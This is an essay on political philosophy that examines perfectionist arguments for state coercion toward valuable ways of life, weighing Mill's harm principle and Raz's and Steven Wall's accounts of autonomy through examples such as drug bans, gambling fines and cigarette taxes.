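# Perfectionist Defenses of Coercing People Toward Valuable Ways of Life

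## What it means to coerce someone toward a good life

Perfectionism, in moral and political philosophy, is the view that some activities, traits and relationships are good whether or not anyone desires or enjoys them. Philosophers call these objective goods, and the usual examples are knowledge, friendship and achievement. In politics, perfectionists add that the state may promote such goods. Most accept that it may sometimes do so by coercion, which means using force or the threat of a penalty to make people act or to stop them from acting. The hard cases concern competent adults who know what they are doing and harm nobody else.

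### Four reasons for one law

Suppose a legislature makes it a crime to sell or use a dangerous recreational drug. One member votes for the bill because intoxicated drivers kill people. Another votes for it because users overdose. A third believes that a life spent mostly intoxicated is a poor one, even for a user who stays healthy and content, because it leaves little room for friendship, work or understanding. A fourth thinks that taking the drug is simply wrong, whatever its consequences, a view that many prohibitionists hold, according to MacCoun and Reuter (2001) in *Philosophical Underpinnings*. The police make the same arrests whatever the reason for the law, but an objection that defeats one of these reasons may not defeat the others.

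The first reason is the least controversial. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), allows society to coerce people only to prevent harm to others, so it permits the argument about drivers but rules out the rest.

Interfering out of concern for the users themselves is paternalism, which means interfering with a person against their will for their own good. The philosopher Steven Wall, in *Enforcing Morality*, gives the example of a fine for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Paternalism is soft when the person's choice is uninformed or not really voluntary, and hard when the person knows the facts and chooses freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* illustrates the difference with Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he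 knows and still wants to cross, only a hard paternalist would keep holding him back.

The same entry distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. What it calls weak paternalism corrects people's choices by their own goals, so it would require helmets only for riders who care about safety but have misjudged the risk. Strong paternalism would also require them for riders who understand the risk and prefer the wind in their hair, on the ground that their goal is mistaken. Perfectionist coercion of a competent adult is normally both hard and strong, which makes it about the most difficult kind of paternalism to defend.

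The legislator who thinks poorly of the drugged life is a perfectionist. If she votes for the ban so that users will have better lives, she is also a paternalist, though with an unusual idea of what benefits people. A helmet protects something that nearly every rider wants to keep, whereas she wants to give users goods that they may not want. Perfectionists need not be paternalists. Some think that great science and art matter in themselves, and would have the state pay for them even if they improved nobody's life.

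The last legislator is a legal moralist, who thinks the law may prohibit conduct because it is wrong, even if it harms no one without their consent. The paternalism entry illustrates this with "dwarf tossing", a barroom contest in which the person thrown takes part willingly, for pay and in protective gear. A legal moralist could ban the contest without claiming that it injures the person thrown or corrupts his character. Legal moralism is harder to separate from paternalism for anyone who believes, with Plato, that doing wrong damages the wrongdoer's soul, because every prohibition of wrongdoing then also benefits the wrongdoer.

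A legal moralist must also say whose morality the law should enforce. The British judge Patrick Devlin answered that it was the society's own. He was responding to the Wolfenden Report, a government-commissioned report of 1957 that recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting adults. Devlin held that a shared morality keeps a society together and that the society may therefore uphold it by law. Wall thinks this view faces a devastating objection, which is that it would give a society whose shared morality included slavery the right to uphold slavery. Perfectionists avoid the objection because they appeal to what is in fact good, not to what most people believe is good. But the decision about what is in fact good will still fall to an official or a majority with beliefs of its own.

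The main rival to political perfectionism is neutrality, the view that the state should not act on any particular idea of the good life. Its supporters disagree about what it requires. According to Wall's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), some would let the state promote a good if the people subject to it consent, and others if there is a consensus in society behind it. A third version holds that the state must not justify its laws by appeal to ideas of the good about which reasonable people disagree. A state that is neutral in this last sense could still ban the drug because of the road deaths, but not on the grounds that intoxication is a poor way to spend one's years. So, as Husak concedes in *Liberal Neutrality, Autonomy, and Drug Prohibitions*, drug bans have better prospects under perfectionist forms of liberalism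 than under neutral ones.

### Many good lives

Perfectionists can support coercion and still accept that there are many good ways of life. Some may have wanted the state to force everyone into a single approved way of life, but perfectionism doesn't require this. Friendship and understanding can both be objective goods even if no common scale ranks a life rich in one above a life rich in the other. Even perfectionists who tie the good to the development of human nature, as Aristotle did, can say that people with different talents develop it best in different ways, one by painting and another by athletics.

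In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall assumes "creative pluralism", a term he borrows from Robert Nozick. Where reason does not rank the available goods, people make something of their own through the mix they choose. Wall has also proposed a limited form of neutrality that perfectionists can accept. On this view, the state should support several ideals of the good even-handedly if they have followers in the society, suit its people, and cannot be ranked by reason.

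A pluralist perfectionist can decline to rank the monk's life against the surgeon's and still hold that some pursuits are worthless, even for people who have embraced them completely. There is no case for pushing the surgeon into the monastery, since nothing shows that she would be better off there. There may be a case for closing off a few worthless pursuits and leaving people to choose freely among everything else. The grounds for coercion shrink as the perfectionist accepts that more goods cannot be ranked.

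### Five ways of promoting a good

Governments have gentler tools than bans, and arguments about perfectionism go wrong when they fail to distinguish between the tools. A town council, for instance, might admire amateur music and despise slot machines.

The council could require residents to attend the good activity, choir practice, and fine those who don't, or it could ban the bad one, the machines. Both are coercion, but a ban leaves residents free to fish, read, or do nothing, whereas compulsory choir practice means they must spend their Tuesday evenings as the council chooses. The council also has to be right about what is good for each resident in particular if it compels an activity, but only about what is bad if it bans one.

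A tax on gambling machines is harder to classify. The encyclopedia's article on perfectionism lists penalties on worthless pursuits among the noncoercive methods, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of coercion that mentions penalties. The amount of the tax probably matters more than the label. Gamblers could still play if the tax were ten cents a spin, but a thousand dollars a spin would effectively ban everyone who isn't rich.

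The council might instead subsidize the rival by paying for instruments and a rehearsal hall. Taxpayers must fund this, so the subsidy relies indirectly on coercion, but nobody has to sing and the machines stay where they are.

Finally, the council could try to shape tastes, through music lessons in schools, public honors for choirs, or a campaign against gambling. It could also use nudges, which change how choices are presented without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, meant them to serve goals that people already have. Their justification would not cover a council that nudged contented gamblers toward the choir. Jeremy Waldron has objected to gentle methods too, arguing that altering people's options in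 order to steer them is manipulative and insults adults who can judge an activity on its merits.

These distinctions matter for reading Wall because he uses "enforcement" unusually broadly, to include "the use of carrots as well as sticks." He starts from the idea of a sanction. Suppose you have been paying a friend's rent while she looks for work, and you tell her you will stop unless she tries harder. You are only threatening to stop helping, but this may move her as effectively as a threat to harm her. States can also withhold benefits they provide, such as pensions and tax deductions for charity. Wall argues that if withholding a benefit is a sanction, it makes little moral difference whether we say the state is enforcing a piece of morality or promoting it. He therefore counts opera subsidies and official statements of disapproval as enforcement, along with the criminal law, and leaves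 open whether such subsidies and statements are indirectly coercive.

That is a reasonable way to define the subject, but it means that a defense of enforcement is not necessarily a defense of coercion. Someone could agree with Wall that the law should enforce more than the prevention of harm, yet support only a bigger arts budget. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz is close to this position. The summary of his chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986) describes a perfectionism that renounces coercion and focuses on maintaining the conditions in which people can choose well. Anyone who wants to enforce a judgment about how to live by threatening fines or prison needs an argument that specifically justifies threats.

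### Autonomy as an ingredient and as a right

Most objections to such threats appeal to autonomy, which means leading one's life substantially on one's own terms. Later writers usually start from Raz's account in *The Morality of Freedom*, which sets three conditions for autonomy. In *Taking Raz Seriously*, Penner classifies one as concerning the person, another the person's circumstances, and the third the person's relation to other people.

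To run his own life, a person needs enough mental capacity to form plans and carry them out. He also needs an adequate range of options. Raz describes a man who has fallen into a pit that holds enough food and water to keep him alive. Nobody pushed him and his mind works well, but he has nothing significant to decide. For Raz the options must also be worthwhile, because he thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue the good. David Enoch, in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, finds that claim too strong. Finally, the person needs independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Someone with a fine mind and plenty of options would still not be running his own life if another person secretly steered each of his choices.

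The drug ban has mixed effects on the three conditions. It removes an option, and it does so by threat, which counts against independence. But some drugs severely damage the capacities that the account begins with, so for some users the ban may protect more autonomy than it takes away. Whether it does depends on the drug, the user and the penalty, so the definition alone can't settle the question.

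Wall treats autonomy as something that can be weighed in this way, as one ingredient of well-being among several. He assumes that it makes a life better even for someone who doesn't care about it, and that it belongs more to long stretches of a life than to single decisions. He uses Mill's example of women who freely enter polygamous marriages that leave them little say afterward. Joel Feinberg described such a life as autonomously chosen but not autonomously lived. Wall counts autonomous living as the ingredient, so for him a free choice can leave the chooser with less autonomy overall, and a restriction can in principle leave her with more.

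Many people instead understand autonomy as a right to decide. When a patient refuses treatment that would save her life, many think her doctor must respect the refusal, even if the treatment would plainly be best for her. Feinberg thought of this right as sovereignty over one's own life, which does not yield to one's own interests. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the resulting objection that paternalism violates this right whether or not its consequences are bad on the whole. Enoch (2021), in *Autonomy as Non-Alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, draws a slightly different distinction, between living in harmony with one's deep commitments and having the final word on a matter. He thinks both are valuable. A woman whose husband arranges everything exactly as she would have wanted lives in harmony with her commitments but does not have the final word.

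Whether a good outcome can justify coercion depends on how we understand autonomy. Suppose the drug ban works, and a man who would have used the drug for twenty years instead raises a family and learns a trade. If autonomy is one ingredient of a good life, we can weigh the option he lost against what he gained, and the gains may well be greater. But if he had a right to decide for himself, showing that his life turned out well does not answer his complaint.

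### From what is good to what anyone may impose

Even someone who rejects such rights cannot infer a permission to use force from a theory of the good alone. The claim that learning a trade is better than twenty years of intoxication does not establish what a police officer may do to a man who chooses intoxication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article holds that perfectionist ethics creates a presumption in favor of perfectionist politics, since other things being equal we should prefer institutions that do more good. But it also holds that this presumption can be defeated, and that a person may consistently accept the ethics and reject the politics.

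Coercing someone toward a good life can fail because of the nature of the goods. Kant denied that we can have a duty to perfect other people, and the article traces such denials to the limits on what one person can bring about in another, since many of these goods require the person's own direction. The law can make a man sit in a classroom, but it cannot make him curious or give him a friend. The state may still be able to make curiosity and friendship more likely, which is an argument for schools and parks more than for penalties. Thomas Hurka, himself a perfectionist, also finds fault with the means, calling coercion a clumsy device for these purposes. Officials may also be wrong about what is good, in which case better enforcement makes things worse.

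Mill and Raz both have firm views about what makes a human life go well, but they conclude that the state should seldom use force to bring good lives about. They reach this conclusion largely because they give autonomy, or something close to it, a large place in a good life.

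## The case for banning such coercion

Skeptics can easily object to forcing objective goods on people, because they deny that such goods exist. Mill and Raz accept that they exist, so a perfectionist who defends coercion has to answer objections that grant this premise.

### Mill on individuality

Mill claimed to rest all of ethics on utility, which he understood broadly to include the permanent interests of beings who can develop. Such beings need what he called individuality, which a person has if he leads his life on his own terms and develops his faculties in doing so. Mill thought people acquire judgment and self-control by making choices, much as they build muscle by using it. He also held that a sensible adult's own way of arranging his life is best for him because it is his own, even if someone else could have designed one that was better in itself.

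The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on perfectionism interprets individuality as an essential part of a good life, which gives Mill a perfectionist reason to oppose coercion. Suppose one man stops gambling after thinking hard about what it costs him, and another stops because he fears the police. Both now have their evenings free, but only the first quit by exercising his own judgment. Officials who force people into better lives damage their individuality, which is part of what makes a life good.

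It's less clear why individuality should outrank every other part of a good life. The article imagines a drug law that keeps many people from ruining their lives and infringes the individuality of only a few. Someone who cared only about how well people's lives go, individuality included, might well vote for this law, but Mill's harm principle forbids it.

Some defenders of Mill reply that legislators will do more good in the long run by following a flat rule than by asking, case by case, whether coercion would make people happier. They accept that the rule will sometimes reduce happiness. The philosopher John Gray defended this view in a book but later gave it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006), one of his reasons was that the harm principle protects liberty completely until someone else suffers a harm, and then even a trivial harm could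 justify large restrictions.

The general idea behind the defense is sound enough. A later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* quotes Leslie Green's point that there can be good reasons to follow an absolute rule even if those reasons are not themselves absolute. But whether the harm principle is such a rule depends on how often legislators would go wrong without it. Mill's account of individuality identifies a loss that coercion nearly always causes, but leaves open how large that loss is.

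### Raz's argument against coercive means

Raz wanted a firmer ban and didn't think utility could justify one. He believed there are many kinds of value and that a government may pursue any of them, but he limited the means it may use. In his view, it may, and sometimes must, create valuable opportunities and get rid of repugnant ones.

1. The state may pursue any sound moral goal, including better lives for its citizens. It may support worthwhile pursuits and discourage worthless ones.
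2. In a society whose culture respects autonomy, a good life is largely an autonomous one, so the state's main duty is to protect and promote everyone's autonomy.
3. Coercion violates autonomy. It subjects one person to the will of another, which expresses domination and disrespect. Criminal penalties also invade autonomy in a "global and indiscriminate" way, because they take away good options along with bad ones.
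4. Anyone who values autonomy highly can accept such a loss only for the sake of more autonomy, either for other people or for the same person later.
5. Harm reduces autonomy, so coercion that prevents harm can bring a net gain. Worthless options don't reduce autonomy merely by being available, or even when people freely pursue them, so coercion against harmless but worthless pursuits brings only a loss.
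6. The state may therefore coerce people only to prevent harm.

Raz thinks that harming someone means diminishing his prospects. He includes harm that people do to themselves, so his ban allows more coercion than Mill's. It would probably let the state stop a man from taking a drug that destroys his ability to plan. But the perfectionist legislator was troubled by the life of a user whose drug leaves him healthy, clear-headed and content to do nothing much, and Raz's ban would not let the state stop that man from taking it.

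Raz needs the third step because he holds that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, illustrates this view with the freedom to be cruel to animals, which adds nothing of value to anyone's autonomy. If slot machines are worthless, then by Raz's standards a town's residents lose nothing that matters when the machines disappear, provided they still have enough good things to do. He therefore has to object to the use of police and courts to enforce a ban, not to the loss of the machines. On his view, a town council could refuse to rent out a hall for slot machines, but it could not fine people for playing them.

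Raz's own view rules out Wall's claim that some people may need access to bad options to have an adequate range of choices, so Raz cannot use that claim to object to losing the machines themselves.

### Prison, fines and the price of cigarettes

Raz's argument about criminal penalties is most convincing when the penalty is prison. Suppose the law jails a man for playing gambling machines. Along with the machines, he loses his job, his evenings with his children, his hikes and his part in local politics. The revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, drawing on the philosopher Richard Lippke, lists other features of prison: little comfort, little privacy, long idleness, and officials controlling the details of the day. Gardner (2007), in *Prohibiting Immoralities*, describes a prisoner who can still decide whether to pace his cell clockwise or anticlockwise. A state that jailed the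 gambler to improve his life would be taking away most of the goods it wanted him to have.

Many criminal penalties take away far less autonomy than this. Jermaine Pennant, a young English soccer player, once started a top-division match for Birmingham while serving a sentence for drunk driving. He had to wear an electronic tag, and the referee let him play once he had padded it under his sock. It would be odd to say that he lacked worthwhile options that afternoon. Raz would have allowed the state to punish him anyway, because drunk driving endangers other people, so the example bears only on how much autonomy a penalty takes away.

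The 2006 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the point with tobacco. Robert Adams, a philosopher who shares Raz's dislike of coercion, thought it would be wrong to impose serious punishment for smoking that bothers nobody else, but entirely appropriate to raise the tax on cigarettes.

In a country that has taken his advice, a regular smoker might pay $2,000 a year in tobacco tax. The government then replaces the tax with a law making it a crime to possess or use tobacco. In the first year, the police catch the smoker four times and fine him $100 each time. His neighbors think about as badly of him as they would of someone who parked illegally. He is now a criminal, but he has $1,600 more than before to spend on things like concerts and train tickets. The criminal law has restricted his options less than the tax did.

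Real prohibitions are seldom so mild. They tend to raise prices and move the trade to criminal gangs, so the money a smoker once paid in tax might go to a smuggler instead. But these objections are practical, and a legislature could meet some of them by keeping fines low and not penalizing sellers. The comparison does show that a criminal penalty can restrict a person's options less than a measure most people would not call coercive.

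Raz accepts that milder forms of coercion do less damage, but he thinks they are all fairly indiscriminate, because nobody can design a penalty that blocks only the repugnant choices. He is right about fines, since a man fined $100 for gambling may have to cancel his daughter's violin lesson. But a tax could have the same effect, and Raz accepts taxation, which he regards as coercive and justified only as far as it protects and promotes autonomy. So he can say that a proper tax makes up for the autonomy it takes away, whereas a fine for harmless gambling does not. That reply relies on the claim in step 5 that worthless options do not themselves reduce anyone's autonomy, and no longer on penalties being global or indiscriminate.

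The 2006 entry questions that claim. It compares a society's options to the branches of a tree, which may do better when a tree surgeon removes a few. Gambling for serious money can damage the families, jobs and long-standing hobbies that gamblers care about most, so some people might run their own lives better without it. The entry says a coercive ban would probably backfire, but for practical reasons. Raz could answer that gambling which ruins a person's prospects is harmful by his definition, so his principle never protected it. That answer is fair, but it means that the more often bad options turn out to damage people's prospects, the more coercion Raz has to allow.

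A better defense of what Raz says about penalties is that every fine is backed by the threat of prison. If the gambler ignores his $100 fine, he will get a summons, and if he keeps ignoring it, officers may eventually come to his door. The full threat is therefore larger than the fine. It also falls hardest on the people most committed to the forbidden activity, since they are the most likely to keep breaking the law and refusing to pay. Anyone proposing a perfectionist fine ought to count this threat against it.

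It isn't enough to defend the ban, though. States also jail people for evading taxes, and a legislature could rule out prison for this fine and collect unpaid amounts from wages instead. The remaining difference is that only the taxed smoker can smoke for fifty years as a law-abiding citizen. That matters to many people, but it concerns how the state regards each smoker and has little to do with how many options he has.

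### What coercion expresses

Raz's objection about subjection to another's will fits this difference much better, because it doesn't depend on how much a person loses. A slave whose owner orders him to do only worthwhile things he would have chosen anyway may have good options and a good life, but on Raz's account he is not autonomous, because he lacks independence. Burra explains that two people can face the same choices while only one suffers an invasion of autonomy, because someone has deliberately interfered with that person. A landslide and a police roadblock can both close the road to a casino, but for Raz only the roadblock invades the gambler's autonomy.

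Gardner agrees that coercion compromises autonomy even if the victim keeps a very wide range of other options. But he points out that a threat coerces only people who consider it when deciding what to do. It doesn't coerce a woman who has never wanted to gamble, or a man who avoids gambling simply because he respects the law. A gambling ban therefore coerces fewer people than it applies to, perhaps far fewer.

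Raz argues that being coerced matters so much, even to people who lose almost nothing by it, because coercion has acquired a social meaning. Forcing people usually cuts their options or distorts their decisions, so people have come to treat force as a sign of disregard or contempt, even where a particular use of it does no damage. Raz allows for exceptions, since nobody ought to feel insulted when a stranger yanks him out of the path of a car. He thinks such cases confirm that the meaning is conventional.

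But conventions vary, and according to Burra, Raz accepts that an option's symbolic importance can differ from country to country, as with the right to vote. He also accepts that coercion by an ideal liberal state, guided by a public morality committed to protecting autonomy, would not express an insult. A $50 fine for gambling might then be humiliating in one country and no worse than a parking ticket in another.

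Conventions also change, so a ban on coercion that depends on a convention lasts only as long as the convention does. A driver who felt insulted by the first seat-belt law may have grandchildren who buckle up without a thought. Similarly, a government could begin with tiny fines for gambling, keep its officials polite, and wait for the sense of insult to wear off. Raz's appeal to convention would then give no reason against larger fines, beyond whatever people lost by paying the extra money.

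Raz's defenders can fairly say that a conventional insult is still an insult. A man who makes an obscene gesture at a funeral can't excuse himself by explaining that it's a friendly greeting elsewhere. As long as people here take coercion as contempt, officials here have a real reason to avoid it. The convention may also last, because it arose from the fact that people usually do lose something when they are forced, and that hasn't changed. This reply shows that the objection to coercion is genuine, but not that it is universal. Someone still has to decide whether a new law breaks the convention or resembles the stranger who pulls a man out of the road.

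A worse difficulty is that the state coerces burglars at least as firmly as it would coerce gamblers. If coercion as such expresses contempt, it expresses contempt for both, yet Raz wants to protect only the gambler. Gerald Dworkin, whose objection appears in the revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, doubts that such coercion expresses contempt for persons at all. He argues that someone who punishes immoral behavior may be showing disrespect only for the behavior.

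An appeal to social meaning can even be used to justify coercion. The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen discusses *State v. Brown*, in which a court convicted a man of assaulting his wife. The court assumed that she had asked him in advance to beat her whenever she drank, because she thought it was the best way to cure her severe alcoholism. Dan-Cohen thinks the conviction was right because beating a person expresses contempt for her dignity, even if she consents and benefits. His reasoning has the same structure as Raz's. If it is sound, the state may sometimes coerce people to prevent indignity, not only harm, and the harm principle is false.

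The most promising way to save Raz's distinction is to appeal to the reason for the coercion. When the police stop a burglar, the state tells him that other people's belongings are not his to take, and it need not judge whether he can run his own life. When it fines a contented gambler to improve him, it tells him that his judgment about his own life doesn't count, even though nobody else has a complaint. That attitude is the same whether the fine is $10 or $10,000, and it persists even when people get used to paying, since the state's reason for fining them hasn't changed.

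Raz moved toward this view in a later essay, "Liberty and Trust." According to *Contemporary Liberalism and Autonomy II* (2009), the essay argues that moral paternalism denies people full citizenship and undermines the trust that citizens need.

This is a strong reply, but it fits poorly with the rest of his view. Raz lets the state coerce people to keep them from harming themselves. A motorcyclist who loves the wind in his hair may feel that the state dismisses his judgment when it makes him wear a helmet, just as it dismisses a gambler's when it fines him for gambling. Raz could say that the helmet protects the rider's power to go on making his own choices, whatever they are, while the fine condemns the gambler's choice. That difference is real, but it is not obvious that it should make the helmet law less insulting to the rider.

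The reply also changes what the argument is about. As the revised entry observes, an argument that rests only on independence is hardly about harm. It is close to Arthur Ripstein's principle that the law should not coerce people unless their conduct wrongfully interferes with the sovereignty of others, which he proposed as a rival to the harm principle. Feinberg's personal sovereignty and Ronald Dworkin's ethical independence are similar ideas. On such views autonomy is a right, and a defense of that right can't simply rely on Raz's claim that autonomy is an ingredient of a good life.

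### How much of the ban survives

The case against prison still holds almost entirely. It is very hard to see how jailing a contented adult for a harmless pastime could make his life better by a perfectionist's own standards, given how much else he would lose. The same objection would apply to long compulsory detention under another name.

For smaller penalties, there is a presumption against coercion but no ban. The 2006 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers restricting the harm principle to imprisonment and adding a duty to scrutinize milder sanctions. It doesn't adopt that proposal before examining what coercion expresses, but Raz's argument doesn't seem to support much more. Gardner describes a principle of toleration that would suit this scrutiny, which requires that a law's invasion of autonomy not be out of proportion to the moral gain. Six months in jail would fail that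 test almost anywhere, but a $50 fine might pass if there were good evidence that people who gave up the machines went on to do something better. The fine would be harder to justify in a country where people saw it as a mark of contempt.

A proportionality test is much weaker than what Raz wanted, because it lets the state weigh cases he hoped to exclude. The natural law theorist Robert George (1991) reached a similar conclusion in *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*. He argued that Raz's perfectionism gives no principled reason to reject laws that enforce public morality, and added that conservatives who share Raz's perfectionism and liberals who reject it are both right about this.

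The dispute over modest penalties is then largely about degree. An opponent of the $50 fine has to say how much autonomy a person loses when the law closes one worthless option and leaves hundreds of good ones open, since it is no longer enough to say that the fine invades autonomy.

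## Wall on how much autonomy is lost when an option is closed

Steven Wall researched his first book at Oxford under Raz's supervision, as Blanco Miguélez notes in *Liberalismo y perfeccionismo*. Wall and Raz agree on much about autonomy. But Raz wanted to ban coercion that prevents no harm, while Wall thinks a law that closes one option often reduces people's autonomy so little that other gains could outweigh the loss.

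### Overrating autonomy

Wall (1998), in *Liberalism, Perfectionism and Restraint*, argued that someone who cares a great deal about autonomy can still want the state to promote valuable pursuits and discourage base ones. Many liberals disagree, because a state that steers people's choices seems to have too little regard for their autonomy. Wall replied that these liberals give autonomy too much weight.

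Wall's book has a chapter on mistakes about autonomy, and Colomer, in *Autonomía y gobierno*, finds three overestimates of autonomy that Wall rejects in the book as a whole. Wall disputes some philosophers' belief that everyone has good reason to live autonomously. He describes people whose own choices, through bad character or bad luck, have led to degrading pastimes or repeated failure. Running their own lives hasn't done these people much good, and they may have no decisive reason to continue.

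Wall thinks autonomy matters only as far as it makes a life better overall, and that more of it doesn't always do so. He therefore disagrees with those who believe the state should give people as much autonomy, or as many options, as it can. In his view, the state may reasonably prefer another good when a small gain in autonomy would require people to give up much of that good. He also rejects the endorsement constraint, the claim that nothing improves a person's life unless that person values it.

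Colomer objects that these arguments threaten the state's duty to provide an adequate range of worthwhile options, a duty Wall wants to keep. If extra options often do people no good, it isn't obvious why taxpayers should pay for them. Wall can answer that a person with two options may gain a great deal from eight more, even if a person with a hundred gains nothing from another one.

According to Blanco Miguélez, Wall held that there are moral limits on how a state may promote even a sound ideal. Repression frustrates and humiliates people, and one good reason for toleration is that these harms are often greater than the harms of leaving people alone. The last chapter of the book applies the theory to practical political problems, but applying it to a particular law requires an estimate of how much the people it restricts would lose.

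In 1998 Wall agreed with Raz that coercion damages autonomy both by removing options and by subjecting one person to the will of another. More than twenty years later, in the lecture *Autonomy and Options*, he argued that the damage from subjection is tiny when the state does the coercing. He reached this conclusion by asking what makes one set of options better than another.

### Why more options can mean less control

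Wall begins with the proposal that people always have more autonomy when their options are more robust. By robustness he means a single score that combines the number and variety of a person's options, and he imagines that someone has found a way to calculate it. If the proposal were true, a law that closed an option without opening another would always reduce people's autonomy.

One problem with the proposal is that people run their lives partly by closing options themselves. A couple who marry as equals give up many possible futures, but they would have less control over their lives if they couldn't do so. So nobody needs the largest possible range of options at every moment.

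The other trouble is that some options are enticing, meaning that people tend to take them up once they are available. The extreme case is the song of the Sirens, which no sailor could resist. People have some power to refuse most enticing options, but they can still give in and do something they had decided, in a calmer moment, not to do. They may lead their lives more on their own terms if the option isn't there.

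Many gamblers seem to agree. In *Theorising Gambling Self-Exclusion Agreements*, Long describes contracts in which a person arranges for others to keep him from gambling for a future period. There is evidence that these contracts help problem gamblers manage their addiction, and several jurisdictions now require gambling operators to offer them. A gambler who signs one has judged that he will manage his life better with fewer options.

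But he has made that judgment himself, whereas a ban closes the option to everyone, including people it never tempted. Not every temptation threatens autonomy, either. Wall insists that people also have an interest in encountering new ways of life, some of which will entice them, and in changing their plans as a result. A young man from a strict religious village who sees his first play and wants to become an actor may be abandoning a good plan or finding a better one. An official who protected only the young man's earlier plans would badly misjudge his interests.

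In such conflicts, Wall advises looking at the person's whole life. If a poorer set of options now would make her life more autonomous overall, she is better off with it. He admits that only someone who knew everything about her, including what would have happened otherwise, could apply this advice exactly, and that the rest of us have to rely on rough judgments. Legislators have to make these judgments about millions of strangers, so theirs will be even rougher.

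### Options that look good and options that are good

Besides the number and variety of a person's options, Wall considers their quality, which he thinks has two dimensions. The first is how well the options serve the person's own outlook. A woman who sees nothing worth doing can't lead her life on her own terms, however excellent her options are. But a man can live autonomously while choosing worthless things, as long as he thinks they are worthwhile and his will is his own.

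The second dimension is how good the options really are. A person can be autonomous without good options, but Wall wants to know how much autonomy contributes to people's well-being, and he thinks it contributes more when they use it for something good. Suppose the residents of two towns find their evening options equally attractive, but one town offers mostly slot machines and the other mostly music and sports. Wall's view implies that the second town has the better set of options, even though the residents could be equally autonomous in both.

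This comparison helps the perfectionist only if the options are equally attractive. If a town shuts its slot machines and opens a concert hall, its options become more valuable but less attractive to a resident who is bored by music. On Wall's account, valuable options that don't engage him do nothing for his autonomy, so a government can't always make up for closing an option by opening a better one.

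### Options a life depends on

Raz's test for whether a person has enough options is whether they let him exercise the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving around, stimulating the senses, engaging the affections and occupying the mind. Wall objects that an Old Order Amish community passes this test but surely doesn't give its members the range of options that autonomy requires. Other philosophers have proposed a list of basic areas in which everyone should have a choice, including politics, intimate relationships, speech and occupation.

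Wall thinks that such lists overlook people's histories. He describes a man who has built his life around family farming when market pressure drives the farms out of business. The man can still choose among hundreds of occupations, so he passes the test, but he can't go on with the life he has made. Wall calls farming a vital option for him, meaning one he must keep to live the life he has already chosen. Raz had also noticed that people become less able to replace a project the longer and more deeply they commit to it.

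If Wall is right, we can't tell how much autonomy a person has lost just by counting the options that remain. Closing the same option might barely affect one person's autonomy but severely reduce another's. His account therefore has a conservative side, because a society that changes quickly will keep closing options that people have built their lives on. It may even be impossible to give everyone in a modern society enough options, because some people need old ways of life to be preserved and others need room for new ones.

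Wall thinks the farmer's interest in farming gives him a claim to it only if that interest is important enough to justify imposing duties on other people, who might have to pay more for food. The farmer's case is stronger if he would find it very hard to take up something else, and if many other people share his interest. A society may still decide to let the farms disappear. Wall asks only that it admit it is putting its prosperity ahead of some people's autonomy, and that it not take comfort in the farmer having plenty of other jobs to choose from.

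### Pebbles and paintings

Raz held that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good. Wall tests this idea on a man who spends his time splitting pebbles on a beach, and largely agrees with Raz about this case. The man presumably thinks there is something worthwhile about splitting pebbles, and because he is mistaken, his autonomy does him no good while he does it. Wall leaves open whether the man might benefit in another way, simply by getting what he wants.

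Wall adds that the option could benefit the man if he turned it down. Someone who could split pebbles all day and deliberately chooses to learn the cello instead has arguably exercised more autonomy than someone who had only the cello. This is a reason to leave some bad options open, but a fairly weak one. People always have plenty of opportunities to choose badly, and Wall thinks that when they already have many good options, adding worthless ones generally doesn't improve the set.

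Immoral options are harder to dismiss. Wall borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's version of the life of Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall accepts that Gauguin wrongs his family, could never justify himself to them, and has no claim to an option that involves treating them so badly. But Gauguin has put years into his art, which is valuable, and he may need this option to live as a painter. Since people can pursue something good in a bad way, he still has a real interest in the option.

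Few of the pastimes that legislators want to ban are as empty as splitting pebbles. Heavy drinkers often drink with friends, and some kinds of gambling take skill. Banning such a pastime closes off something good along with the bad, and the loss is greatest for the people who have put the most into it.

### Threats and natural obstacles

In the lecture, Wall separates two questions that bear on Raz's contrast between a police roadblock and a landslide: whether the police have wronged the driver, and whether the roadblock leaves her with a worse set of options than the landslide would have.

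Wall discusses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A stranger tells you that your car is likely to be damaged if you park it in a certain spot. You take this as a threat, but then learn that he was only warning you about construction work overhead. You will probably stop resenting him, but you have no more places to park than you had before.

The usual reply is that a person who gives in to a threat isn't acting on her own will. Wall objects that this is a worry only when the threat is unjustified. If someone threatens to hit you unless you stop beating up a stranger, he is enforcing morality, and it would be odd to complain that he has subjected you to his will. Wall also points out that circumstances, like threats, can compel people to do what they would never have chosen. A woman who cancels a trip because of a pandemic may be no more able to act on her own will than one who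 cancels because the government has forbidden travel. Wall thinks being able to act on one's own will is more fundamental to autonomy than being free from the will of others.

Wall even finds a reason to think that threats restrict people less than warnings do. If we always have some reason to stand up to an unjustified threat, that reason weakens the case for giving in, whereas we have no similar reason to stand up to a danger we are warned about, such as falling bricks.

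Most writers on autonomy nevertheless think that unjustified threats are worse for a person's options, and Wall tries to explain what could be right about this. People exercise autonomy among others, and it benefits them more when those relationships are good. Suppose a husband forbids his wife to see one of her friends and threatens to leave if she disobeys. She loses the friend, but she also does everything else that week under the threat. Wall calls this additional damage the differential, meaning the harm that unjustified interference does to the quality of a person's options beyond the loss of the options it closes.

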